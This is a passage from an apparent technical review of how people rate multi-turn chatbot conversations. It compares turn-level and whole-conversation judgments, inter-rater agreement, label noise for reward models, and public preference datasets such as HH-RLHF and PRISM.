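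The rest probably comes from what the worker could see. The Reddit model often wrote replies that made little sense in context. A worker who has just asked a question notices when one of two replies ignores it, and workers' written reasons for choosing the fine-tuned model often included words such as "follows", "responds" and "contradicts". Someone who reads two finished conversations didn't ask the questions, and has to compare conversations that also differ in topic and human partner. When asked which speaker sounded more human, these readers chose the fine-tuned model only 54% of the time.

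But choosing a reply at each turn also hides some of the weaker bot's faults. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, so the Reddit model mostly continued conversations that the better model had written. It seldom had to build on its own mistakes, so failures that grow over several turns had little chance to appear.

The evidence that whole conversations reveal subtler differences is much weaker. Win rates against the smaller BlenderBot were 56% to 61% when raters chose between whole human-bot chats, and 49% to 55% when they chose at each turn. The turn-by-turn figures come from an average of 231 choices each, or about 38 conversations, which implies a standard error of about eight percentage points. Smith and colleagues write that they would need many more pairs of models to support a general rule.

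In the length comparison, all the side-by-side procedures gave the bot with longer replies at least 73%, while ratings of one bot at a time gave it 52% to 65%. Seeing two replies or two conversations together makes a difference in length obvious, and workers who chose the longer replies used words like "detailed" and "longer" in their reasons. The study doesn't show whether these workers were right to value the extra detail. If they weren't, preference pairs teach a reward model to overvalue length, whether they compare single turns or whole conversations.

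Turn-level choices show when in a conversation a difference appears, which a single verdict on the whole conversation would hide. When judged on preference, the largest BlenderBot won only 26% of first replies against the smaller model, apparently because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often, but it won 56% of second replies.

Smith and colleagues also tried mixing one turn-level choice with every five choices between self-chats. On preference, this scored 80%, 54% and 69% in the three comparisons. The mixture kept nearly all the sensitivity to length but gained little in the comparison involving the Reddit model, where turn-level choices alone had scored 93%.

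All four bots are older than ChatGPT. Turn-level choices did best when a bot's replies ignored the previous message, which rarely happens with current assistants. The finding that different procedures gave different verdicts on the same bots is still relevant.

### Which turns count in the final rating

In the single-bot procedures the same worker rated every reply and then the conversation, so Smith and colleagues could estimate how much each reply counted. They averaged the answers to the three questions and fitted the final score $s$ as a weighted sum of the six turn ratings $q_t$:

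$$s \approx a + \sum_{t=1}^{6} w_t\, q_t$$

The weights $w_t$ tended to be larger for later turns. Smith and colleagues suggest that this reflects a recency bias, in which workers remember the latest replies best and give them too much weight.

The regression shows that late replies predict the final score better than early ones do, but not that workers gave them too much weight. Early replies were mostly greetings, and a bot can't repeat or contradict itself until it has already said something, so the later replies may have mattered more to the quality of the conversation. A worker rating the sixth reply has also read the first five, so a low mark may reflect annoyance with all of them.

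*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that ratings of successive turns are not independent observations, because each message depends on the ones before it. If any two ratings in a six-turn conversation have a correlation of 0.3, then 231 ratings contain about as much information as 92 independent ones. Correlated ratings also make it harder to separate the weight of the fifth turn from that of the sixth. Smith and colleagues' estimates of the hours needed for a significant result are too low for turn-level choices, because their test counts every choice as an independent observation.

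An experiment could test whether raters who score whole conversations give too much weight to the ending. It would put the same bad reply early in some conversations and late in others, and have some raters give their score only after a delay, because psychologists have found that recency effects are strongest when people judge immediately. If raters do have this bias, a policy trained on their scores would learn to end conversations well at the expense of the middle.

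A conversation's overall rating may not be a weighted sum of its turn ratings. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), in *SENSE-7*, collected 695 conversations between 109 employees of a large technology company and chatbots based on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. After each conversation, the employees rated the empathy of every reply, and then of the chatbot overall. Conversations with even one "poor" turn had much lower overall ratings. This suggests that one bad reply can lower the overall rating by more than its share of the average, although users who already disliked a conversation may have rated its replies more harshly afterward.

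Suh and colleagues nevertheless used the average of the turn ratings as the correct answer when they tested whether an LLM judge could recognise the empathy of a whole conversation. Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad reply. Only 20 of the 672 conversations in the test had an average rating of poor or very poor.

### Changing the format without changing the unit

Choosing between two replies differs from rating a conversation in format as well as in what is judged. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) measured the effect of format alone. In the study, 33 graduate students judged 720 pairs of replies from a public Anthropic dataset. Two students judged each pair, and each of them both rated the two replies from 1 to 5 and chose between them.

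The students agreed about as much on ratings as on choices, although developers usually prefer choices because they expect more agreement on them. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices that included strength of preference. When the researchers converted the ratings into choices, kappa was 0.38 for the converted ratings and 0.40 for the original choices.

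Students also labeled pairs differently in the two formats. A student judging the same pair in both formats gave the same label (A, B or no preference) in only 60% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats, but in about 12% of cases the student switched from preferring one reply to preferring the other. The pairs that students disagreed with each other about were mostly different in the two formats.

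Suppose a study finds that choices at each turn and ratings of whole conversations lead to different verdicts 40% of the time. Given these figures, the difference between choosing and rating could explain all of that disagreement, without any effect from judging turns rather than conversations. The cleanest comparisons in the BlenderBot results are therefore between columns with the same format.

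Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, found a similar effect over the length of a conversation. Their 38 participants went through part of a 23-turn negotiation exercise, chose at each turn between a scripted reply and one by a fine-tuned Llama 3, and later rated both. The model's rating for overall quality fell relative to the script's by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points over the exercise. Participants chose the script more often than the model at 20 of the 23 turns, but their choices showed no significant trend. The test for a trend in the choices used only 23 percentages, while the ratings provided 874 data points, so it may have had too little data to detect one.

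### Ranking several systems at every turn

Turn-level choices can agree very well with whole-conversation scores when the aim is to rank systems. In *FFAEVAL* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people talked to five chatbots at once. All five answered each message, and the user picked the best reply, which was added to a history that all the bots shared. The bot with the most picks won the conversation, and a rating system designed for multiplayer games combined the results. For comparison, other annotators scored whole ordinary conversations with each bot.

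Turn-by-turn picks and scores for whole conversations produced the same ranking for five English and for five Chinese chatbots, and their scores had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. When annotators ranked single replies to a fixed context, two of the ten chatbot pairs in each language came out in the wrong order. The English annotators needed about 250 minutes to evaluate 2,000 replies with turn-by-turn picks and about 530 minutes with scores for whole conversations.

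Both the successful method and the one that ranked replies to a fixed context collect turn-level labels, so the unit being rated can't explain why their results differed. Only the successful method used live conversations, and the length of those conversations mattered. When Ma and colleagues limited them to one or two turns, they never recovered the full ranking, however many conversations they included, because some bots gave good first replies but poor later ones.

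Without the shared history, two pairs in the Chinese ranking were in the wrong order. The bot that users picked first also became more likely to win later turns, because users were answering that bot and their messages made less sense to the others. But when bots share a history, no bot has to continue from its own rejected replies, a drawback already seen with BlenderBot.

Ranking five systems correctly is also easier than labelling training data. Averages over hundreds of replies can be right even when many of the individual labels are wrong, but a reward model has to learn from those labels.

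### InterMT: both labels as training data

In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of both single turns and whole conversations to train reward models. Their dataset has 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images, such as a user asking for a cake design and then for changes to it. AI agents wrote both the users' follow-up questions and the replies, so people only did the rating.

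The raters scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four dimensions: how well the text matched the images, how good the images looked, how well the reply fitted the conversation so far, and how well it was written. They then scored the whole conversation on five: awareness of context, helpfulness and completeness, whether the assistant recognised the crucial steps, the match between text and images throughout, and consistency of style.

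Some of the dimensions overlap heavily. Scores for how well text and images matched correlated at up to 0.81 with scores for how good the images looked. Among the conversation-level dimensions, helpfulness correlated most strongly with context awareness and image consistency. Chen and colleagues also report that conversations made of plausible, high-scoring replies could still leave out important steps or drift in style, failures that turn-level labels would miss.

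Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. One learned from pairs of replies to the same history, the other from pairs of conversations that shared only their opening question. Learning turn-level preferences worked better than learning conversation-level preferences directly. Yet models trained on conversation-level labels predicted turn-level preferences better than models trained on turn-level labels predicted conversation-level ones. They suggest that preferences about whole conversations are more stable because they reflect what a user wants overall.

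The findings are compatible if turn-level preferences are easier to predict. In an invented example, a model trained on turns gets 70% of turn-level pairs and 58% of conversation-level pairs right, while a model trained on conversations gets 62% and 60%. Each model beats the other on the kind of label it was trained on, but the turn-level model does better on turns (70%) than the conversation-level model does on conversations (60%). Transfer from conversations to turns (62%) also beats transfer from turns to conversations (58%), even though training on turns is still the better way to predict turn-level preferences. Which direction transfers better depends more on how hard the two tests are than on which labels are better.

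The conversation-level test was probably harder, since two whole conversations can differ at every turn. The reward models had only 3 or 7 billion parameters and an input limit of 8,192 tokens, which long conversations with several images may exceed.

The two kinds of label weren't independent either. Raters scored the turns first and based their conversation scores on them, which builds some transfer into the data. Raters who saw only the finished conversation might have given labels less like the turn scores. These results also concern only how well a reward model predicts labels, so they don't contradict the success of conversation-level training in Education Dialogue, which tested the trained policies.

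Chen and colleagues also tested six commercial models from 2024 and 2025 as LLM judges. Averaged over dimensions, the judges gave the same score as the human raters 61% to 67% of the time for single turns and 51% to 57% of the time for whole conversations.

Nearly all of that gap comes from one dimension, the match between text and images across the conversation, on which the judges agreed with people only 5% to 30% of the time. Agreement on the other four conversation-level dimensions averages 61% to 65%, about the same as for turns. Correlations are still lower for conversations (0.09 to 0.19) than for turns (0.18 to 0.24), but both ranges are so low that the judges may often have matched people's scores by guessing common values. When choosing the better of two items, the judges were right 50% to 54% of the time for turns and 51% to 55% for conversations, where chance is 50%. The judges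 were unreliable at both levels, and the results are poor evidence that length made them less reliable.

### What each unit detects and misses

Studies from 2026 that collect both turn-level and conversation-level ratings on newer models are either very small or rely on LLM judges. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), four people talked to a robot that used Claude to reply. Their enjoyment averaged 3.92 when they rated it turn by turn and 4.50 when they rated it afterwards. A final rating can therefore differ from the average of the turn ratings, but four people are too few to show whether it is usually higher or lower.

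*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used an LLM judge to score the safety of whole mental-health conversations and of each exchange within them. The average of the exchange scores closely followed the conversation score, even though the judge scored each exchange without seeing the earlier messages. Either method might therefore be enough to rank chatbots by how often they say something unsafe. But a judge that sees only one exchange can't detect a reply that is harmless by itself but dangerous given what the user said ten messages earlier, and an average can hide one dangerous reply among many safe ones.

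Across these studies, rating each turn works well for catching replies that don't fit the previous message and for finding the turn where a system starts to fail. It misses omitted steps and gradual drift, as well as the effects of a system's own mistakes when the rater's choices keep correcting its course. Rating the whole conversation can capture all of these, along with the outsized effect of one bad reply. However, raters who only read the transcript are less likely to notice incoherence when they rate the conversation as a whole, and whole-conversation ratings may give too much weight to the ending.

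Raters can overlook a failed task whether they rate each turn or the whole conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use software tools over several requests, and an LLM judge scored their dialogue quality and task completion. The agents' rankings on these two measures had a correlation of only 0.23, and every agent completed less than 40% of the dialogues.

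## How far people agree when they judge long conversations

Agreement studies can compare one person's rating of a long conversation with other people's ratings, the same person's rating on another occasion, the view of the user who held the conversation, or what happened next. A rating can agree well with one of these and poorly with another.

### Measuring agreement

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two raters with this formula:

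$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share they would agree on by chance. If each rater approves 90% of conversations, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so actual agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. If each rater approved half of the conversations, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with missing ratings, and it can count a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

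Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the items. If one rater always scores a point lower than the other, their rank correlation is 1, but their kappa is below zero because they never give the same score. A correlation of 0.9 and a kappa of 0.3 could therefore come from raters who agree to a similar degree.

### Agreement between outside raters

The sharpest drop in agreement comes from a study of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave eight users 30 tasks. After every turn, the users scored the response from 1 to 5 in half of the tasks and the interaction so far in the other half. Outside annotators then listened to the recordings and scored the response for 950 turns and the interaction so far for 700.

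The annotators' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 for single responses and 0.26 for the interaction so far. *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019) describes the study in more detail and gives the lower figure as 0.20.

The amount of material that annotators had to keep in mind probably doesn't explain the difference in agreement, because those who scored single responses also had the full conversation and were instructed to use the user's next message. But the two groups answered different questions. Those scoring single responses judged whether the system had understood and satisfied the request, and their scale defined every grade in those terms. That question has a fairly clear answer when the request is to play a song.

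The question "How is the interaction going so far?" is harder to answer, partly because users strung unrelated requests together, such as music followed by a calendar appointment. Annotators had to mark where a new interaction began, but their kappa on those boundaries was only 0.16, so two annotators could be scoring different stretches of the conversation.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since different annotators scored different tasks in the two conditions. Experience may also have helped, as three novices who scored single responses reached a correlation of 0.75 rather than 0.94, though that is still far above 0.26. Neither score is a rating of a finished conversation, but the last "so far" score in each session comes close.

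In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had the same people rate both turns and whole conversations. Fifty-one users brought their own questions to 25 human agents, who imitated a search assistant and looked up the answers. Nine outside raters, in groups of three, later read each conversation in full, graded every turn from 0 to 4, and then graded the conversation as a whole.

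When the three raters disagreed, Chu and colleagues asked them to reconsider, first alone and then after seeing the others' grades. For whole conversations, the raters then met to discuss their reasons. The table gives Fleiss' kappa at each stage, both for all five grades and for a split between satisfied (3 or 4) and not satisfied.

| Stage | Conversation, five grades | Conversation, satisfied or not | Turn, five grades | Turn, satisfied or not |
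|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grades | −0.13 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.28 |
| After reconsidering alone | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| After seeing the others' grades | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| After discussion | 0.96 | 0.99 | – | – |

A negative kappa means that raters agreed less often than chance would predict. This can happen when raters habitually use the scale differently, for example when one gives good conversations a 4 and the others give them a 3. Chu and colleagues found that raters confused these two grades. In more than 85% of their cases, at least two raters gave the same grade and the third was within one grade of it.

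On the simpler question of whether the user was satisfied, the raters agreed somewhat more about turns (0.28) than about conversations (0.17). This gap is much smaller than in the Alexa study, and it disappeared once the raters reconsidered. The conversations averaged only about three answers from the agent, so length probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

Agreement can be modest for single replies too. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a dataset from the freelancing platform Upwork. Professional writers composed conversations about everyday tasks, such as choosing a phone or following a recipe, and language models, including GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, proposed replacements for individual messages. Five raters compared each replacement with the original in content and style, and judged whether it was a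 reasonable way to continue the conversation.

Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. The text before the judged message averaged only 560 characters, roughly a paragraph. The graduate students who judged pairs of single replies in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment agreed only slightly more, with kappas of about 0.4 to 0.5. Low agreement about a long conversation is therefore weak evidence that its length caused the disagreement.

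### Does length lower agreement, or does the question get vaguer?

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to ask raters the same question while varying how much they read. *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) came close to this with replies from 40 conversations about films, each 10 or 11 messages long. Crowdworkers saw none, some or all of the earlier messages. They judged whether a recommendation was relevant to the user's request. In a separate task that also showed the user's next message, they judged how useful the reply was.

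| Earlier messages shown | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Some | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| None, plus the user's first statement of what they wanted | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Workers who read more of the conversation agreed more often about which replies were relevant. Users usually said early on what kind of film they wanted. Workers who hadn't seen this had to guess, and they rated more replies as relevant than workers who had.

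Workers agreed less about usefulness when they saw everything. Siro and colleagues attribute this to conflicting evidence. In some conversations, the system recommended a film the user had already mentioned seeing, and the user then said they would watch it. A worker who knows only that the user accepted the recommendation will call it useful, but workers who also know that the user had seen the film have to decide which fact matters more.

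With 40 replies, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so most of these differences could be chance. Still, the last row shows that workers agreed at least as much when given one well-chosen message as when given the whole conversation, with much less to read. GPT-4 summaries of the conversation helped less, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.63, and some workers complained that the summaries left out the user's emotions.

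Agreement was high within each group of workers but could be low between groups. Workers who saw no earlier messages and workers who saw all of them gave the same usefulness label to only 15% of replies, which is less than random labels on a three-point scale would normally achieve.

These experiments suggest that people disagree more because the questions are vague than because the conversations are long. But the experiments covered only short conversations. Someone who reads a two-hour coding session may well forget the beginning, and we can't tell from ten-message conversations about films how much that affects agreement.

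A cleaner test would be to cut the same long conversations at several points. At each length, raters would answer a precise question, such as whether the assistant had kept to the user's stated budget, and a general one about quality. Half the raters would also get a rubric, a written guide that defines each grade. If agreement fell with length even on the precise question, the likely cause would be memory or fatigue, and having raters read and score one segment at a time might help. If it fell only on the general question, a rubric would be the better remedy. Including some experts among the raters would show whether knowledge of the subject makes a difference.

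### The same rater on another occasion

Two people may disagree because their tastes differ, and developers might want to preserve that difference. Taste is a less likely explanation when one person rates the same item twice and gives different ratings. Retests also help set a limit on how often people can agree with each other. If a rater gives their settled view on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite view otherwise, two of their answers to that question will match only 82% of the time.

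Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for unplanned retests in PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs in which one person had scored replies to identical or nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart.

The replies in a pair could differ, so that 20% isn't a retest rate. Only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same reply, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. Scores within these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

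Ghafouri and colleagues selected all 44 pairs because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so the average gap describes only the inconsistent cases. Calculating how often identical pairs received inconsistent scores would also require the number with similar scores. There were at most 683 identical pairs in total, so at least 6% were inconsistent by this standard, and the true share could be much higher.

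Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable. The matching covered the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the earlier messages. One person gave "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips" scores of 100 and 50. Ghafouri and colleagues class this as a response with no real preference behind it, because nothing in the exchange could justify a difference. But if the earlier tips were good in one conversation and poor in the other, the person may have been scoring the conversation so far, which would be the same ambiguity as in the Alexa study.

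Ghafouri and colleagues' second analysis does provide a rate, using 281 pairs of ratings from PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are. In each pair, the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing in different words. The two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of the pairs. However, the ratings cover only three pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues decided themselves which wordings were equivalent.

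Neither analysis includes a second rating of a whole conversation. Developers could get one cheaply by asking the same raters to rate a small share of finished conversations again a few weeks later, in shuffled order.

### Outside raters and the user

Most labels come from people who weren't in the conversation. In the Alexa study, the annotators' average score for single responses correlated at 0.76 with the users' own scores. For scores of the interaction so far, the correlation was 0.36 in the first paper and 0.32 in the second.

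Poor agreement among the annotators explains part of this drop, since a noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything. If two raters' scores have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are random, the correlation between the average of three raters and a perfectly measured quantity can be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{3r}{1+2r}}$$

With $r = 0.20$ the limit is 0.65, and the observed 0.32 is half of that. For single responses the limit is 0.99, and the observed 0.76 is about three quarters of it. Even after this correction, outsiders came closer to the users' view of single responses than to their view of the interaction so far. The users' scores for the interaction so far may also have been less reliable. Some users were unsure how to score it, and Bodigutla and colleagues dropped the turns where this happened.

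Chu and colleagues compared their outside raters' grades with those of users who had graded the same conversations. When all three raters gave the same grade, it matched the user's in 62% of cases, or 91% if satisfied and highly satisfied count as one grade. When two raters agreed and the third differed, the user's grade matched the majority's in 48% of cases, the minority's in 37% and neither in 15%. When Chu and colleagues merged some of the grades, the minority's share was between 22% and 36%, depending on which ones they merged. These shares cover only split votes, but those are the cases in which a majority vote is supposed to help.

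Discussion made the raters agree with each other much more, but only slightly more often with the user. Their kappa for whole conversations rose from −0.13 to 0.96, while their median grade matched the user's in about 35% of conversations, up from 33%.

For preference pairs, the order of two conversations matters more than their exact grades. When a user had graded two conversations differently, the raters' first grades matched the user's order 71% to 77% of the time, depending on how Chu and colleagues combined the three raters' grades. After discussion, they matched it 71% to 72% of the time. The discussions therefore didn't improve agreement with users about order, though a developer who saw only the kappas would have concluded that they had greatly improved the data.

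Another of their tests used pairs of conversations in which the same user was satisfied with one and dissatisfied with the other. The task was to use ratings to pick the satisfying one.

| Ratings used | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The user's own ratings of the turns | 86–88% |
| Outside raters' ratings of the turns | 65–70% |
| Outside raters' ratings of the conversation | 65–69% |

The ranges cover different ways of combining turn ratings and different stages of revision. Using outsiders' ratings of whole conversations instead of their ratings of turns made almost no difference, but using the user's own ratings made a large one. Part of the user's advantage may come from consistency, since the same person graded the turns and then the conversation in one sitting. Giving more weight to early turns improved the predictions, whereas later turns mattered more in the BlenderBot ratings.

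Chu and colleagues also examined 33 conversations in which the user's rating and the outside raters' were at least two grades apart. In 29 of them, the user was less satisfied than the raters. The most common complaint was that answers were too short to be useful. Others concerned slow replies, an aggressive tone or outdated information, problems that a reader with no stake in the answer can easily miss.

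Casual conversation shows a similar gap. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) studied people who chatted with an Alexa chatbot at home and chose to leave a rating from 1 to 5. Experienced annotators read the transcripts, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and rated the whole conversation. The average of their marks for each conversation correlated at 0.50 with their own ratings but only 0.16 with the users' ratings. An automatic measure of how positive the users sounded correlated at 0.38 with the users' ratings.

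Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the annotators missed the users' tone of voice, and that users forget earlier parts of a spoken conversation that an annotator can reread. The reliability of the annotators' ratings could also matter. On a separate set of written conversations, three crowdworkers rated each reply and reached an alpha of just 0.31.

Turn ratings seem to be more useful when the user has a definite task, perhaps because a transcript shows a failed booking but may not show boredom. In the later Alexa paper, ten users completed assigned tasks and rated each session. Adding predicted turn ratings to a model of session satisfaction raised its accuracy from 68% to 79%.

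The user's rating is still the wrong target for some purposes. Users can be satisfied with wrong answers, and an expert may notice a mistake that the user missed. But agreement among outside raters is a poor substitute for asking users whether they were satisfied.

### What the rest of the conversation reveals

An outside rater can get closer to the user's view by reading what the user said next. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers score 100 film recommendations on a scale from 0 to 100. Three workers scored each recommendation in each of two conditions, with and without the user's next message. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user would be.

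The median usefulness score was 70 when workers couldn't see the user's next message and 56 when they could. Without that message, workers scored usefulness much as they scored relevance. For example, a film in the right genre looked useful until the next message showed that the user had already seen it.

Including the next message slightly lowered agreement on usefulness, from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.56, but raised the correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.55 to 0.66. Judged by agreement alone, the version without that message would have seemed better. The experts weren't the users, though, and if they had also read the next message, some of the increase in correlation would reflect that shared information.

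Siro and colleagues also argue that seeing the next message settled workers' disagreements about ambiguous requests. Of the roughly 50 replies in the half that workers had disagreed on most, between 18 and 25 moved into the low-disagreement half when workers saw the next message. But if disagreement in the two conditions were unrelated, about half would move by chance. The count is therefore not evidence of a general effect, although the individual examples are plausible.

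One more message still doesn't show how the conversation ended. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) simulate the rest of it in *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*. In conversations that offer emotional support or ask for charitable donations, they generate several replies at each point and continue the conversation from each reply with a user simulator. They prefer the reply that more often leads to a good ending, such as a user who has voiced all of their worries or decides to donate.

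A person who compared the same two replies without seeing how the conversation continued after each one might reasonably call a tie. Raters find it hard to choose between two good replies even when they don't have to predict anything. In the pilot for UPHELD, raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, and Subasic and colleagues switched to a yes-or-no question.

When human raters judge two replies as tied but simulated continuations of the conversation favor one, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the raters or the simulation is wrong. If one reply succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, it takes about 130 continuations of each to rank them correctly with 95% probability. With only a few continuations, many apparent differences will be due to chance, and even a large number can't correct for a simulator that reacts differently from real people.

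### What noisy labels cost

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take the majority. Suppose that one of two conversations really is better, that each rater picks it with probability $p$, and that raters make mistakes independently. The majority of $n$ raters, with $n$ odd, is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k} (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If the two answers are also equally common, the expected kappa between two such raters is $(2p-1)^2$. This formula gives a rough estimate of accuracy from a published kappa.

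| Chance that one rater is right | Kappa between two raters | Raters needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | about 65 |
| 70% | 0.16 | about 15 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 3 |

The number of raters needed grows roughly with $1/(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$, so it rises steeply as their accuracy, $p$, approaches 50%. UPHELD's kappa of 0.33 would put its raters' accuracy near 80%. In Chu and colleagues' study, the first conversation grades had a kappa of 0.17 for satisfied or not, which would put those raters near 70%. Both estimates are rough, because UPHELD mixes several scales and most of the search users were satisfied.

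Reliable labels take more rater time when conversations are long. If a rater needs ten minutes to read and compare two conversations, one reliable label takes 70 minutes of total rater time with seven raters and almost 11 hours with 65. A clearer question that raised rater accuracy from 60% to 80% would reduce the number of raters needed from 65 to seven, saving about nine tenths of the time.

A reward model doesn't need every label to be right, because it learns from patterns across many pairs. Random mistakes shrink the score differences that a Bradley–Terry model learns, but they don't reverse them. With a fixed budget, developers can often do better by labelling many conversations once each than by labelling a few many times. They still need about nine times as many labels if each is right 60% of the time rather than 80%, because each carries roughly a ninth of the information. A test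 set still needs repeated ratings, because each of its labels has to be trustworthy.

More labels help only with mistakes that raters make independently. Suppose in one out of five conversations the user disliked something that outsiders can't see in the transcript, so outsiders choose wrongly. A panel of 65 outsiders will be nearly unanimous about those conversations but wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. A reward model trained on the panel's votes will learn the same mistake, however many conversations the votes cover.

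## What public multi-turn preference datasets record and leave out

Few research groups can afford large panels of raters, so openly published reward models are mostly trained on a few public datasets. Several of these datasets contain long conversations, but their makers asked raters to judge each turn and seldom asked for an overall judgment at the end.

### How the main datasets came about

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons. According to Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, crowdworkers talked to an assistant that offered two candidate replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful reply. In both tasks, the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

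Developers use the pairs from the second task to train a reward model to prefer the less harmful reply. But the crowdworkers kept the more harmful reply at each turn, so the history before each pair consists of those replies. The model is therefore trained on many conversations in which the assistant has already misbehaved several times, and few in which it has behaved well under the same pressure.

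Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations in OpenAssistant, a 2023 dataset of about 161,000 messages. Each conversation is a tree: a message can have several replies by different people, and the conversation can continue from more than one of them. Volunteers also ranked the alternative replies to the same message, but they did not rank the full paths through a tree.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a free website for comparing models, write to two anonymous models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or against both. The 2023 release has 32,980 comparisons of up to three turns each, according to *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026). Visitors could send further messages before voting, so a vote after three turns compares two parallel conversations and is the closest thing to a conversation-level label in the older data. But both models received the same messages, and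 a follow-up may make sense as an answer to only one model's reply. The release also doesn't record whether the visitor was judging the last reply or all three.

A later release, Arena 140K, contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. Suh and Chang explain that by then, visitors could continue a conversation after voting, with a new pair of models that received the earlier messages. Each vote covers part of a session that may be much longer, and after the first vote, the models are continuing a conversation that other models began.

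Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, from 2024, contains about 80,000 pairs selected from earlier public datasets. Li and colleagues chose it for their *MUSIC* experiment because they considered it typical of reward model training data. Most of its pairs have a single turn, and the longer ones differ only in the last reply.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons collected from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn, the annotator chose among four replies written by the same Llama model. The 90,256 conversations lasted two to four turns, and 54% have a recorded choice at the third turn and 35% at the fourth. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons. The published list of fields includes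 a preferred reply and an explanation for each turn, but no rating of the whole conversation.

### PRISM step by step

PRISM comes closer than most datasets to collecting feedback on whole conversations. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through the paid research platform Prolific and recorded 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

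A participant first chose whether to have a conversation about anything, about their values, or about something controversial. They wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant didn't see. The participant then continued the conversation with the highest-scoring model, and the system broke ties at random.

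From the second message on, the participant rated two replies, both from that one model. The two differed because language models choose their words partly at random. Kirk and colleagues report that these pairs were more alike in style and content than the opening replies and received closer scores. Participants had to continue for at least one more turn, and the researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten turns. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, and the number that continued dropped sharply after the second.

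After the last turn, participants rated the assistant on qualities such as factuality and fluency, and said how much each had influenced their choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), who reanalysed the data in *ABSTRACT PRIORITIES, CONCRETE REWARDS*, point out that the instructions told participants to consider their first message and the top-rated reply to it. The answers are therefore labels for the first turn, however long the conversation was. The only feedback on the whole conversation is free text, averaging 29 words, in which participants described what was good, bad or missing. A Bradley–Terry model can't use this text until someone turns it into scores or choices.

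Most of the numerical data also concerns the opening turn. PRISM has rated replies to 27,172 user messages, of which 8,011 opened a conversation and 19,161 came later. Each later message has two replies, which form one pair, so the later turns yield 19,161 pairs. Four replies to an opening message form six pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted an average of 3.7 rated replies per opening, so the openings yield at least 40,000 pairs, or about two thirds of all the pairs a reward model could learn from.

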